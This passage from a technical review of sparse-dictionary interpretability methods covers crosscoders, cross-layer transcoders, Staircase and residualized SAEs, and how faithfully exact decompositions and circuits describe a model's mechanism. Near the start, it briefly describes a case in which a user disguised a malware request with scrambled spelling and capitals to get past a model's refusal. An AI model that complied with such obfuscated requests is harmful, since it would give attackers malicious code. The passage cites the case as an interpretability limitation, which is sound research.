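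These percentages describe the whole activation, and the error's share of a particular target's input can be much larger or smaller. A target that reads a direction missing from the dictionary could receive most of its input from the error, while another target receives none. In an extreme case from Ameisen and colleagues, a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capital letters. The model refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the source of the refusal. A top-$k$ share calculated from the features alone could still have been high.

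## Dictionaries built to avoid repeating features across layers

Grouping repeated features after training takes work, and the result depends on the researcher's criterion. Researchers can instead train dictionaries in which a feature that lasts for ten layers takes up one entry rather than ten. Every such design needs a rule for when features at two layers count as the same, and existing rules differ considerably in what they merge.

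### Crosscoders

A crosscoder describes the residual stream at every layer with a single list of feature activations. In the basic version, which comes from Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, the encoder adds up readings from all the layers, and each feature has a separate decoder vector for each layer:

$$f_i = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_l e_i^{(l)} \cdot x^{(l)} + b_i\Big), \qquad \hat{x}^{(l)} = b_{\text{dec}}^{(l)} + \sum_i f_i\, d_i^{(l)}$$

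Training minimises the reconstruction errors of all the layers together, plus a sparsity penalty:

$$\sum_l \big\|x^{(l)} - \hat{x}^{(l)}\big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \sum_l \big\|d_i^{(l)}\big\|$$

The penalty multiplies a feature's activation by the sum of its decoder vectors' norms across layers. A feature with an activation of 2 and decoder vectors of norm 1 at ten layers adds 20, the same as ten separate SAE features with activations of 2 and decoder vectors of norm 1. Merging copies therefore doesn't lower the penalty, but it frees nine dictionary entries for other features. Concatenating the ten decoder vectors and using the norm of the result would add only 2 × √10, or about 6.3. Lindsey and colleagues preferred the sum because it makes the loss comparable with that of ordinary SAEs and helps reveal features that belong to only a few layers.

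A hypothetical circuit illustrates the benefit of crosscoders. Two features are present at five successive layers, and MLPs partway through combine them into a third feature, which is present at the last three of those layers. Separate SAEs for each layer would need 13 features, ten for the first two and three for the third, and most of the causal arrows between them would only link a feature to itself at the next layer. An ideal crosscoder would need three features and two arrows.

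A crosscoder trained on all the layers of an 18-layer model had a much lower loss than 18 separate SAEs with the same total number of features. This is good evidence that the model's layers share a lot of linearly correlated structure. But each crosscoder feature has vectors for all 18 layers, so it takes as much compute to train as 18 SAE features. At large compute budgets, the crosscoder needed about twice as much compute as the SAEs to reach the same loss.

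The crosscoder did far better than the SAEs when Lindsey and colleagues counted the active features needed to describe the whole model at once, because the SAEs' count includes every copy of a repeated feature. In theory, clustering SAE features with similar activations could give the same result. Lindsey and colleagues expect this to be difficult in practice because of the randomness in SAE training, and the low overlap between dictionaries trained with different seeds supports that expectation.

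Restricting each feature to a window of neighbouring layers would reduce the compute needed for training. The loss improved fairly steadily as the window widened from one layer to all 18, so no intermediate width gave most of the benefit for a fraction of the compute.

### Feature drift

Because a crosscoder feature has a decoder vector for each layer, its direction can change with depth while its activation stays the same. Lindsey and colleagues call this feature drift. Most features were strongest at one layer and weakened on either side, often gradually. Their directions were much more stable than chance but drifted substantially, even across layers where the feature remained strong. Some features kept nearly the same direction throughout, while others persisted through the whole model but changed direction quickly.

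The residual stream doesn't rotate the features it carries, so a feature's direction can drift only if some block writes to the stream. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder that read the stream before an MLP and reconstructed both that stream and the MLP's output. The features formed three clear groups: those present only before the MLP, only in its output, and in both. For features present in both, the two directions were only weakly aligned on average. MLPs therefore seem to relay many features along a new direction rather than reinforcing the old one.

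Drift may also arise when an MLP writes "Texas" whenever "Dallas" is active and little else in the data activates "Texas". A crosscoder can then save a dictionary entry by using one feature for both, with a decoder vector that turns from "Dallas" towards "Texas" between layers. The feature's meaning would change between the layers even though its activation is the same at both.

### Using crosscoders to trace causes

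The basic crosscoder is poorly suited to tracing causes because its encoder reads every layer, so a feature's activation can depend on layers after the one under study. Lindsey and colleagues also tested a "weakly causal" version, in which each feature reads from one layer and reconstructs that layer and all later ones. It needed slightly less compute than the basic crosscoder to reach a given loss, but its performance for a given dictionary size lagged by a factor of three to four.

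With this version, a researcher who traces a layer-10 target to a feature that reads at layer 1 can assign credit directly to layer 1, without following a chain of copies through the layers in between. Lindsey and colleagues warn that the resulting causal description probably differs from the model's actual mechanism. If the blocks at layers 4 and 7 helped keep the feature strong, the direct attribution omits their contribution.

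### Crosscoder features driven by one or two layers

Lindsey and colleagues judged how far a feature spreads across layers by the lengths of its decoder vectors. *fmxcoders* (Demou, Koromilas and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is misleading because a feature can write to many layers while its activation depends on only one or two.

They measure the spread with a quantity they call coherence. For each layer, they set the crosscoder's input from that layer to zero and record how much the feature's activation changes, as a fraction of its original value. Functional coherence is the sum of these changes divided by the largest one. If removing one layer changes the activation by 80%, removing either of two others changes it by 40%, and removing any other layer has no effect, the functional coherence is 1.6 / 0.8 = 2. Norm coherence is the same ratio computed from the lengths of the decoder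 vectors.

With eight layers, both measures range from 1 to 8. In a crosscoder for Pythia-410M, norm coherence averaged more than 7, while functional coherence averaged about 2. Demou and colleagues attribute the gap to the standard crosscoder design, which doesn't link a feature's vectors at different layers or use a loss that discourages a feature from depending on a single layer.

Their alternative, the fmxcoder, changes both. It builds the encoder and decoder vectors for all features and layers from a smaller set of shared components, so an update at one layer also affects the others. During training, it also blanks out each layer's input at random, with 5% probability in the main experiments, but must still reconstruct every layer. A feature that reads only one layer fails whenever that layer is missing. Neither change alone had much effect on functional coherence, but together they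 roughly doubled it.

The fmxcoder also produced more features with a recognisable meaning. GPT-4o-mini classified 405 of the standard crosscoder's 16,384 features for Gemma 2 2B as being about a concept, compared with 3,319 of the fmxcoder's. High-coherence features included one for US states and cities and one for verbs of advocacy, while the least coherent ones responded to digits, brackets and fragments of words.

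The fmxcoder also had lower reconstruction error than the standard crosscoder, though it didn't always match separate SAEs. On Gemma 2 2B, the mean squared error was 3.29 for the standard crosscoder, 2.07 for the fmxcoder and 1.58 for the SAEs. On GPT-2 small, the fmxcoder had the lowest error of the three. It added less than 10% training overhead. Each result comes from a single training run on eight middle layers of a model.

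Spreading a feature's dependence over more layers may not be what makes it useful. The fmxcoder without random blanking had a functional coherence of about 2, no better than the standard crosscoder's, yet its features were the best at classifying text. On Gemma 2 2B, its average F1 score was 81.9, compared with 73.0 for the version with blanking and 51.2 for the standard crosscoder. Most of the improvement over the standard crosscoder must come from the shared components.

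Low functional coherence also doesn't show that a crosscoder repeats features. If the stream carries a direction unchanged through eight layers, reading it at one layer is enough to reconstruct it at all eight. The weakly causal crosscoder reads from a single layer by design, so its functional coherence would always be 1, yet it can still merge copies. Testing for repetition directly would require counting near-copies among the crosscoder's features.

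### Cross-layer transcoders

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) also reads each feature at a single layer, but it predicts MLP outputs instead of reconstructing the stream. Ameisen and colleagues define it as follows, with $x^{(l)}$ now standing for the stream as the MLP at layer $l$ reads it:

$$f^{(l)} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{(l)} x^{(l)}\big), \qquad \hat{m}^{(l)} = \sum_{l' \le l} W_{\text{dec}}^{l' \to l} f^{(l')}$$

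The prediction for the MLP at layer 5 uses the features of layer 5 and every earlier layer. Each feature has a separate decoder vector for each layer it writes to, so the direction it writes can change from layer to layer.

A CLT models only what MLPs write, so a direction that the residual stream passively carries never produces repeated features. When MLPs at three layers reinforce a direction by each writing it, separate transcoders have three contributing features, while a CLT can merge them into a single feature at the first of those layers.

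The sparsity penalty encourages this. For each feature, it is

$$\lambda \tanh\big(c\,\|d_i\|\,f_i\big)$$

where $d_i$ joins all the feature's decoder vectors end to end and $c$ is a constant. Because tanh levels off at 1, a strongly active feature costs about $\lambda$ no matter how many layers it writes to. Seven strongly active copies cost about $7\lambda$, and one feature that does the work of all seven costs about $\lambda$. The crosscoder's penalty offers no such discount.

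Ameisen and colleagues measured the effect on an 18-layer model. In graphs for a capital-city analogy, paths from the input tokens to the output averaged 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer. The separate transcoders produced a path through seven Copenhagen features, which disappeared with the CLT because it represented the whole chain with features at layer 1.

However, the longer graph, unlike the CLT's, showed the Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthened one another in turn. Ameisen and colleagues say that if the model does the same, the CLT is unfaithful to the model's mechanism here. A toy model in *Cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits* shows that a CLT can rewrite a circuit of several steps as a sum of single steps.

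CLTs are large because each layer's features need a decoder matrix for their own layer and each later layer. A CLT for a 36-layer model such as Qwen3-8B needs 666 decoder matrices, compared with 36 for separate transcoders. CLTs are also hard to train well. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one on Qwen3-8B with JumpReLU and found that 41.2% of its features were dead and that it left 32% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained.

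Zhuo and colleagues did better with a version of TopK that selects the 360 strongest features on each token from all layers combined. Only 3.2% of features were dead, and unexplained variance fell to 27%. Selecting ten features from every layer left almost as little variance unexplained overall (27.6%), but more than 40% in layers 15 to 19.

When the number of active features per layer wasn't fixed, the CLT used about 14 features per token at layers 3 and 16 but fewer than one at the last layer, because features from earlier layers supply part of that layer's output. A graph built on such a CLT will therefore attribute much of the last MLPs' output to features that read the stream far earlier. The 27% that remains unexplained becomes error nodes, so merging features still leaves unlabelled contributors.

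*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) questions whether the dictionary is needed. It finds that many transcoder features closely match single MLP neurons and reports similar patterns in CLTs. It describes grouping related neurons from different layers into supernodes as more promising. With that approach, merging would again happen after training.

### Staircase SAEs

Crosscoders and CLTs don't give each layer a list of its own active features. In *SCALAR*, Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025) wanted to keep that list, so that the blocks between two layers must account for every connection between their features. Their Staircase SAEs share weights across layers. The SAE at the first position in the model has $n$ features. Each later SAE reuses all the features of the one before it, with the same encoder and decoder vectors, and adds $n$ new ones, so the SAE at position $i$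 has $n \times i$ features.

Each SAE keeps its own biases, so it can switch off an inherited feature by giving it a large negative bias. Because the weights are shared, the whole set has only about 1.5% more parameters than separate SAEs with $n$ features each. A multi-layer SAE also shares its vectors between layers, but it makes every feature available at every layer, whereas here each layer adds its own features.

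Fillingham and colleagues trained a toy transformer with four layers and 216,000 parameters on Shakespeare. At a given layer, 55–75% of the active features came from the sets introduced at earlier layers. The researchers consider this result compatible with the pass-through features that Balcells and colleagues found in GPT-2 small.

The figure doesn't measure how many features persist, because an inherited feature may not have been active earlier. Training at later layers also adjusts the shared vectors, so a feature from the first set could be inactive at the first position and active only at the fourth.

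In another of their experiments, later layers could use the earlier features but couldn't adjust them. The later layers rarely used these features, and this version performed worse than ordinary SAEs. If the stream simply carried most directions forward, features that suited one layer should have suited the next without adjustment. Drift would explain why they didn't, although training may also just favor features that each layer can tune for itself.

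### Measuring how many connections matter

Fillingham and colleagues built the SCALAR benchmark to test whether sharing simplifies circuits. For two SAEs at different depths, they estimate how strongly each upstream feature affects each downstream one, using gradients averaged along a path from zero to the feature's actual activation. They then keep only the $n$ strongest connections, compute each downstream feature from the upstream features still connected to it, and run the rest of the model on the result.

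The damage is the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and those of the cut-down version, which is zero when the two agree. The absolute score is the area under the curve of damage against $n$. A low absolute score means a few connections are enough to preserve the model's behaviour. The relative score divides this area by the number of possible connections between the two SAEs.

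Across whole transformer blocks, Staircase SAEs did 63.15% better than ordinary TopK SAEs on the relative score and 29.46% worse on the absolute score. The gap comes from the division. Two neighbouring SAEs with $n$ features each have $n^2$ possible connections, while the first two Staircase SAEs have $n \times 2n$ and the last two have $4n \times 5n$. Expressed as multiples of the values for TopK SAEs, the results for the four blocks are:

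| Block | Absolute score | Possible connections | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.93 | 2 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 6 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 2.07 | 12 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 2.26 | 20 | 0.11 |

At block 3, the absolute score is more than twice as bad, but dividing it by 20 gives a relative score that is 89% better. Fillingham and colleagues acknowledge that adding features that never fire would improve the relative score in the same way. They use it because the absolute score can favour small dictionaries with dense connections. But someone reading a circuit has to follow the connections that matter, however many others were possible, so the absolute score seems the better guide to how simple the circuit is.

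The results were better across feedforward blocks (the MLP together with the residual stream that bypasses it), where staircase SAEs improved the total absolute score by 19.24% and the relative score by 59.67%, but the absolute score improved only at the first of the four blocks. In GPT-2 small, the relative score improved by 38.7% over the three layers tested, though the extra possible connections could account for some or all of this improvement.

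Sharing weights didn't make the features harder to understand. In a blind comparison of 1,000 features of each kind from GPT-2 small, people preferred the TopK feature 348 times and the Staircase feature 342 times, and had no preference in the rest.

### Residualized SAEs

A dictionary can also avoid repetition by never seeing the repeated part. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, chose a few layers of a model and fitted an affine map (a matrix plus a constant vector) that predicts the stream at each chosen layer from the stream at the one before. They then trained each later SAE only on what the map failed to predict:

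$$r^{(m+1)} = x^{(m+1)} - \big(A_m x^{(m)} + c_m\big)$$

Here $m$ is the number of chosen layers. To reconstruct the full activation, they apply the map to the previous chosen layer's reconstruction and add the new SAE's output.

This gives an additive account of a late layer. With three chosen layers, and leaving out constants and scale factors, the reconstruction at the last is

$$\hat{x}^{(3)} = A_2 A_1 D_1 f^{(1)} + A_2 D_2 f^{(2)} + D_3 f^{(3)}$$

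where $D_m$ holds the decoder vectors of the SAE at chosen layer $m$. A target at that layer can draw on features from all three layers without counting any of them twice. However, $A_1$ and $A_2$ come from a regression on the model's activations, not from the model's weights, so they summarise how the layers correlate and don't follow the paths between them.

For Pythia-1.4B, Poduval and colleagues used layers 0, 6, 12 and 18, with dictionaries of 65,536 features. To measure redundancy, they found the highest cosine similarity between each feature's decoder vector and any other, then averaged over features. With 80 active features per layer, this average was 0.189 for the residualized SAEs and 0.222 for ordinary ones. Residualized SAEs also had the lower average at every other sparsity they tested. But 0.189 and 0.222 are both far below the similarity of about 0.7 that other researchers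 use to identify near-duplicates, so the average could fall without any change in the number of near-duplicates.

Ordinary SAEs explained 82–90% of the variance in the original activations, while residualized SAEs explained 78–86%. Yet when Poduval and colleagues replaced the activations at all four layers with reconstructions of clean activations, the model predicted text better with the residualized SAEs at every sparsity. With 320 active features per layer, the residualized SAEs gave a prediction loss of 2.398, compared with 2.260 for the unmodified model.

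Explained variance is a doubtful measure of dictionary quality in Pythia-1.4B. Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that one direction accounts for about 96% of the variance at the model's middle layer, because a few activations are enormous. A dictionary can score high on explained variance by reproducing that direction and still miss much of the rest. In Qwen 2.5 7B, an SAE explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

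The two methods use different numbers of features to reconstruct a late layer, which complicates the comparison of their prediction losses. With 80 active features per layer, an ordinary SAE reconstructs layer 18 from 80 features, while the residualized reconstruction uses features from all four chosen layers, or about 320. Both methods use the same number of features to describe the four layers together, but residualized SAEs do not give a sparser description of any single late layer.

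When each replacement fed into the next during a single run, ordinary SAEs did better with very few active features, while residualized SAEs did better with 160 or 320 per layer. A residualized SAE with too few active features loses information that the affine map can't restore in later layers. In Gemma 2 9B, with 160 active features per layer, residualized SAEs raised the loss by 0.74 to 1.09, depending on the spacing between the chosen layers, compared with 1.59 to 2.37 for ordinary SAEs.

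Poduval and colleagues also compared the damage from replacing all the layers at once with the sum of the damage from replacing each one alone. For ordinary SAEs, the joint damage was much smaller than the sum, especially with few active features. A chain of copies would produce this pattern, just as it does when researchers ablate the copies one at a time. With 80 or more active features per layer, the joint damage for residualized SAEs was much closer to the sum. This suggests that they removed some repetition, though errors that partly cancel could also contribute.

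Residualized features were usually better than ordinary SAE features for detecting a property of a text from a few features. But in Pythia, ordinary SAEs were usually better at removing a misleading attribute, such as one that happens to correlate with the right answer, without harming the useful information.

### Training for fewer connections

Other designs leave the repeated features in place and try to simplify the connections between them. Jacobian SAEs, which Lucy Farnik and colleagues introduced in 2025, penalize how much each downstream feature's activation changes when an upstream feature's does. With TopK and $K$ active features on each side, at most $K^2$ of these derivatives are nonzero, which keeps the calculation manageable across a single MLP.

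In Fillingham and colleagues' toy model, Jacobian SAEs improved the total SCALAR score across MLPs by 8.54% over TopK SAEs. They did better in the two middle layers but worse in the first and last, and the team couldn't train them effectively across whole transformer blocks.

Sparsely connected transcoders go further by removing connections, using a learned mask that sets which upstream features each downstream feature may depend on. The mask is the same for every input. If the dictionary has split "animal" into "elephant", "lizard" and "cat", a downstream feature that responds to animals needs a connection to each of them, so limiting connections doesn't solve feature splitting.

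*Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) replaces reconstruction with prediction. The method trains the last layer's features to preserve the model's output, then works backwards, training each earlier layer's features to predict the features of the layer after it. This favours information that later layers use, but a feature that matters at every layer would still need an entry in each dictionary.

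### What each design counts as the same feature

Most of these groups compared their design with ordinary dictionaries, but they used different models and measures, so their results can't be used to rank the designs, though the rules for merging can be compared directly.

| Design | Merges features at different layers when they have | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Staircase SAE | The same encoder and decoder vectors | More possible connections; misses features that drift |
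| Crosscoder | The same activations, in fixed proportion | About twice the training compute for the same loss |
| Cross-layer transcoder | Effects on several MLP outputs that one earlier feature can predict | Many decoder matrices; can hide intermediate steps |
| Residualized SAE | Content that an affine map can predict from the earlier layer | Lower explained variance; weak with few active features |

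If the residual stream carries a direction passively across layers, the Staircase SAE, the crosscoder and the residualized SAE can all represent it once, and a CLT has nothing to merge. If the direction turns gradually, a Staircase SAE will probably use more than one entry, because a single pair of vectors can't fit both the initial and final directions. A crosscoder can follow the turn because it has a separate decoder vector for each layer, and the residualized SAE's affine map can include the rotation.

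The designs also differ in how they handle an MLP that reads "Dallas" and writes "Texas". A Staircase SAE has separate features for the two because their directions differ. A residualized SAE may treat "Texas" as old information, since an affine map can learn to add the Texas direction whenever the Dallas direction is present. The dictionary would then have no new feature for "Texas", even though the model computed it at that layer. A crosscoder would merge the two only if they nearly always fired together.

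Directions that appear at different layers on different tokens cause the opposite problem. Lawson and colleagues found that the layer at which a feature fires changes from one token to the next. A crosscoder feature has one activation per token, and its decoder vectors fix how that activation is distributed over the layers, so a crosscoder needs at least two features for a direction that appears at layer 2 on some tokens and at layer 8 on others. Dictionaries that share vectors across layers can use the same entry for both.

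## When an exact decomposition is a faithful one

Merging copies shortens an account of a model, but a short account can still be wrong about how the model works. Researchers call a good account "faithful", and the word covers at least four claims.

| Claim | What has to agree |
|---|---|
| The contributions add up | The listed terms and the target's pre-activation |
| The reconstruction is accurate | The dictionary's output and the model's activation |
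| The behaviour is the same | The outputs of the explanation and of the model on some set of inputs |
| The steps are the same | The responses of the explanation and of the model to the same intervention |

Mechanistic faithfulness is the claim about steps. An account can satisfy the other three without it.

### What the weaker claims require

Contributions always add up exactly if the reconstruction error counts as one of them, because the error is defined as whatever the features don't reconstruct. This is true even for a dictionary of random vectors. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) calls its own exact decomposition "an accounting identity" that doesn't test faithfulness. To test faithfulness, the researchers kept the attention heads they had named and the late MLPs, and replaced the output of every other head with a reference value. They did this only at the position where the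 model answers, so the test covers how the model reads information there but not how it assembled that information at earlier positions.

Good scores for individual features are also weak evidence. In the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point to sparse autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values. These autoencoders still scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

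Accurate reconstruction doesn't ensure that the model still works when the dictionary's output replaces the original activations. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* distinguishes how well a transcoder's output matches the MLP's from how well the whole model runs with transcoders in place of its MLPs. Scores based on attribution graphs can differ from both. Among four transcoder designs that Zhuo and colleagues compared, JumpReLU had the worst reconstruction but the second-best replacement score. They attribute the high score to JumpReLU having more active features per token (452 compared with 360), which gave influence more paths through the graph.

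*how far can observation take us* defines an explanation of a model's behaviour as observationally faithful if it gives the same output as the model on every input in a stated domain. Researchers can rarely check every input, and agreement on a single input is weak evidence of faithfulness. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out that a circuit could compute a very different function that happens to agree with the model on that input.

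Testing many inputs helps less if they are nearly all of one kind. A circuit that reaches the right answers by the model's own steps should also reproduce most of the model's mistakes. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) examined a circuit for choosing the recipient's name in a sentence about two people. The circuit agreed with the model on 98.7% of the prompts that the model answered correctly, but reproduced only 9.3% of its errors. When the researchers built the circuit from equal numbers of correct and incorrect examples, it reproduced 44.2% of the errors, and agreement on the correct answers fell to 91.4%.

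### Many sums for one activation

Redundancy gives a reason to doubt that an exact sum describes the model's steps. The argument has four premises:

1. A dictionary has more features than the stream has dimensions, so many sets of feature activations add up to the same vector.
2. These sets assign different contributions to the features, although the total is the same.
3. The sparsity penalty favours some sets over others.
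4. The penalty depends on the number or size of the activations, and not on how the model produced the vector or uses it.

It follows that nothing in the penalty guarantees that the favoured set is the one the model uses.

Identical decoder vectors are the simplest case. Suppose two features share a decoder vector, the stream contains 5 units of it, and its dot product with the target's encoder vector is 0.4. The two features together contribute 2.0, however the activation is divided:

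| Activations | Contributions | L1 penalty | Active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 0 | 2.0 and 0 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 and 1 | 1.6 and 0.4 | 5 | 2 |
| 2.5 and 2.5 | 1.0 and 1.0 | 5 | 2 |
| 0 and 5 | 0 and 2.0 | 5 | 1 |

The L1 penalty is the same for all four decompositions. A penalty on the number of active features rules out the middle two but is equal for the others. Choosing between those is harmless if both features have the same label, but it changes the explanation if one is labeled "distress" and the other "urgency".

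A sparsity penalty can also select a set of features that misdescribes the model. Let the stream be (3, 4), and let the dictionary contain (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The stream is 3 times the first vector plus 4 times the second, or 5 times the third. Both kinds of penalty are lower for the single feature. But suppose an attention block wrote (3, 0) and an MLP wrote (0, 4), and that one target reads the first coordinate and another reads the second. In the sparse decomposition, both targets depend on the one feature, so switching it off should silence both. In the model, removing the attention block's output silences only the first target.

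Both accounts give correct totals for both targets, and only the intervention separates them.

### What the encoder settles

Once a dictionary is trained, its encoder computes each feature's activation from the residual stream by a fixed formula. Each feature therefore has exactly one contribution on a given input, so the contributions aren't arbitrary and a researcher can't shift credit from one feature to another.

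An exact decomposition doesn't show that its contributions describe the mechanism. The transformer never runs the encoder. Training optimizes the encoder to reconstruct activations sparsely, and a different random seed can produce another encoder that divides the same activation differently. Both encoders would give definite contributions that add up exactly.

Sparsity could still help identify the directions actually present in an activation. If every activation were a sum of a few sufficiently distinct directions, as Peng, Kleinberg and Garg assume, the sum would determine which directions were present. The premises show only that sparsity doesn't guarantee the right decomposition. Whether it finds the right one in a particular model is an empirical question that we can't answer from reconstruction error alone.

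### A feature that the model doesn't have

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) argues that the problem became more serious when researchers moved from SAEs to transcoders. An SAE describes what an activation contains, so an odd choice of features may be inconvenient but doesn't misrepresent the contents. A transcoder describes how a block turns its input into its output, and different computations can produce the same output from the same input.

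Olah's example is a layer that returns the absolute value of each input, which takes two ReLU neurons per coordinate:

$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

A transcoder trained on random sparse inputs learned almost exactly these features. Olah then made one input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$, recur in 5% of the training data. The transcoder developed an extra feature that detects $p$ and writes $p$. The real layer processes $p$ like any other input, but using one feature for the whole pattern is sparser than using three for its coordinates. Such features appeared only when the data contained repeated inputs and the penalty favored sparsity.

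The transcoder's output is correct on $p$ but can be wrong after a small change to the input. Suppose the extra feature's activation is $\text{ReLU}(p \cdot x - 2)$, which is 1 on $p$. Lowering the second coordinate of the input from 1 to 0.5 changes the real output to (1, 0.5, 1). The feature's activation falls to 0.5, so if no other feature fires, the transcoder's output is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5).

The Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs, captures this difference. Olah added a penalty for any mismatch between the transcoder's Jacobian and the layer's. The extra feature largely disappeared, although the features for the three coordinates were slightly rotated. Comparing full Jacobians would take a great deal of computation in a real model, but multiplying both by random vectors gives an estimate with much less. A perfect match may also be undesirable, because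 neurons that represent several features at once add small effects to the Jacobian that a clean explanation should omit.

With an ordinary L1 penalty, the transcoder in this experiment also learned duplicates, using its spare features to repeat ones it already had, so Olah used a tanh penalty instead. Unlike the feature for $p$, which makes the explanation false, duplicates only make it longer.

### A replacement that is exact on one prompt

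Ameisen and colleagues face the same difficulty in a whole language model. They first build a *replacement model*, which is the original model with a CLT in place of its MLPs. With their largest CLT for an 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. They tested only prompts that the original answered correctly with less than 80% confidence, to exclude trivial cases.

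To build an attribution graph, researchers use a *local replacement model*. They run the original model on one prompt, record the CLT's error at each MLP, and add those errors back as constants. They also fix the attention patterns and normalisation scales at their recorded values. Every activation and output then matches the original model's exactly. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* notes that the match holds only on that prompt, because the errors are specific to it.

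Adding the error back would make the match exact with any transcoder. If a transcoder always output zero, its error would simply be the MLP's whole output. Ameisen and colleagues compare their model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point but diverges from it elsewhere. They therefore define mechanistic faithfulness by how similarly their model and the original respond to perturbations.

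The tests made the same change to both models at one token and compared the effects on later layers. The changes included random directions, encoder vectors, and shifts in an upstream feature. One layer later, the two effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. A cosine similarity of 0.8 alone implies an error of at least 0.36, so most of the disagreement at that layer seems to be in direction rather than size.

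The local replacement and the original model disagreed more with each further layer. Agreement in direction declined gradually, while the size of the effects could become badly wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the fixed normalisation scales are responsible, since the original model rescales its stream after a perturbation and the local replacement doesn't. Larger dictionaries did slightly worse on direction and clearly worse on size, even though they reconstructed activations better. Separate transcoders for each layer gave broadly similar results, though their error was smaller after one layer and then grew somewhat faster.

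These figures seem less encouraging than the 0.72 rank correlation between graph influence and ablation effects. A ranking can be roughly right while the predicted sizes are wrong, so the two tests measure different things. Both tests hold attention patterns fixed, so neither can detect an error in how the graph treats attention.

Some of the confirmations that researchers report for attribution graphs are almost guaranteed. If a graph shows that A excites B, B excites C, and C promotes a word, inhibiting A in the original model will nearly always inhibit B. With attention fixed, A's direct effect on B is linear, through A's decoder vectors and B's encoder vector, and inhibiting A changes what those decoder vectors write. Only the effects on C and the word really test the graph. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their tests were coarse, since they typically perturbed several features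 at once and used the layer that gave the largest effect.

Redundancy makes finer tests difficult. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) scored CLT features by ablating them one at a time and found no effect for most. On average, about 185 features had any effect in Gemma 2 2B and about 255 in Llama 3.2 1B. A missing effect could mean that the model doesn't use the feature or that other features make up for its absence.

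### Circuit scores and redundant parts

Marks and colleagues test circuits by removing everything else. For a circuit $C$, they set every node outside it to its average value and measure the model's performance, $m(C)$. They define faithfulness as

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

where $M$ is the full model and $\emptyset$ is the empty circuit, with every node at its average. If the full model scores 4, the empty circuit 0 and the circuit 3, faithfulness is 0.75. For completeness, they calculate the same ratio for everything except the circuit. The ideal scores are 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness, unlike in attribution graphs, where a higher completeness score is better.

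Their main test was subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, where the model has to continue a phrase such as "The athlete that the managers like" with "does" rather than "do". Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while neuron circuits needed about 1,500 to account for half. Removing just a few of the circuit's features from the full model eliminated its performance on the task. They measured circuits from layer 2 onwards because earlier features tend to respond to particular words, and the test sentences used different ones.

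Some of those nodes are reconstruction errors. The errors made up 1–15% of the variance in the activations, but removing the residual-stream errors severely disrupted the model. Removing the errors for attention and MLP outputs did less damage. To get a circuit small enough to interpret by hand, Marks and colleagues raised the threshold for including nodes. The resulting circuit for sentences like the one about the athlete had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21, so it accounts for about a fifth of the behaviour.

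Redundancy affects the two scores in different ways. Suppose three parts of a model carry the same information to the output, and a circuit includes only one of them:

| Arrangement | Faithfulness (ideal 1) | Completeness (ideal 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of three copies | 0 | 0 |
| Three equal contributions that add up | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Three backups, any one sufficient | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a circuit contains only one of a mechanism's three parts. If the parts are backups for one another, the circuit looks perfectly faithful, and only the completeness score shows that the other two are missing. If the parts form a chain, the completeness score looks perfect because removing any link breaks the chain, but a single link does nothing alone. Both scores are ideal only when the circuit contains all three parts, so a researcher who optimises both will list every backup.

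A circuit can also get a high faithfulness score without behaving like the model. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* describes a final set of 189 heads that performed the task better alone than the intact model did. The score depends on how researchers choose the nodes. *RelP* (2025) estimated each node's importance differently and found more faithful circuits than the gradient method of Marks and colleagues, at least when the circuits excluded the attention and MLP errors.

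Using models that are easier to interpret doesn't remove the problem. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates earlier work on transformers whose weights are mostly zero and presents evidence that the small circuits extracted from them may not match the models' computations.

### Removing parts in every combination

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case of matching a model's behaviour without matching the steps that produce it. For every training example, someone invents a set of weights that gives the right output on that example and declares it the only part of the model that matters there. The result reproduces every output in the training data, but it is a lookup table that someone could build without looking inside the model.

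To rule this out, they require the output to stay correct when any combination of the unimportant parts is removed, not only when all of them are. The lookup table fails this test because leaving in the weights for other examples would interfere with the answer. Two parts that cancel each other must both count as important, because removing only one changes the output, even though removing both does not.

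They apply this requirement to a model's weights rather than its activations. Their method splits each weight matrix into a sum of simple pieces and trains the pieces against an adversary that searches for the most damaging combination of removals. In a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, it used about 10,000 pieces, of which around 205 mattered at a given position. The pieces must add up to the original weights, apart from a small remainder, so they can't form a different kind of network, as a transcoder can.

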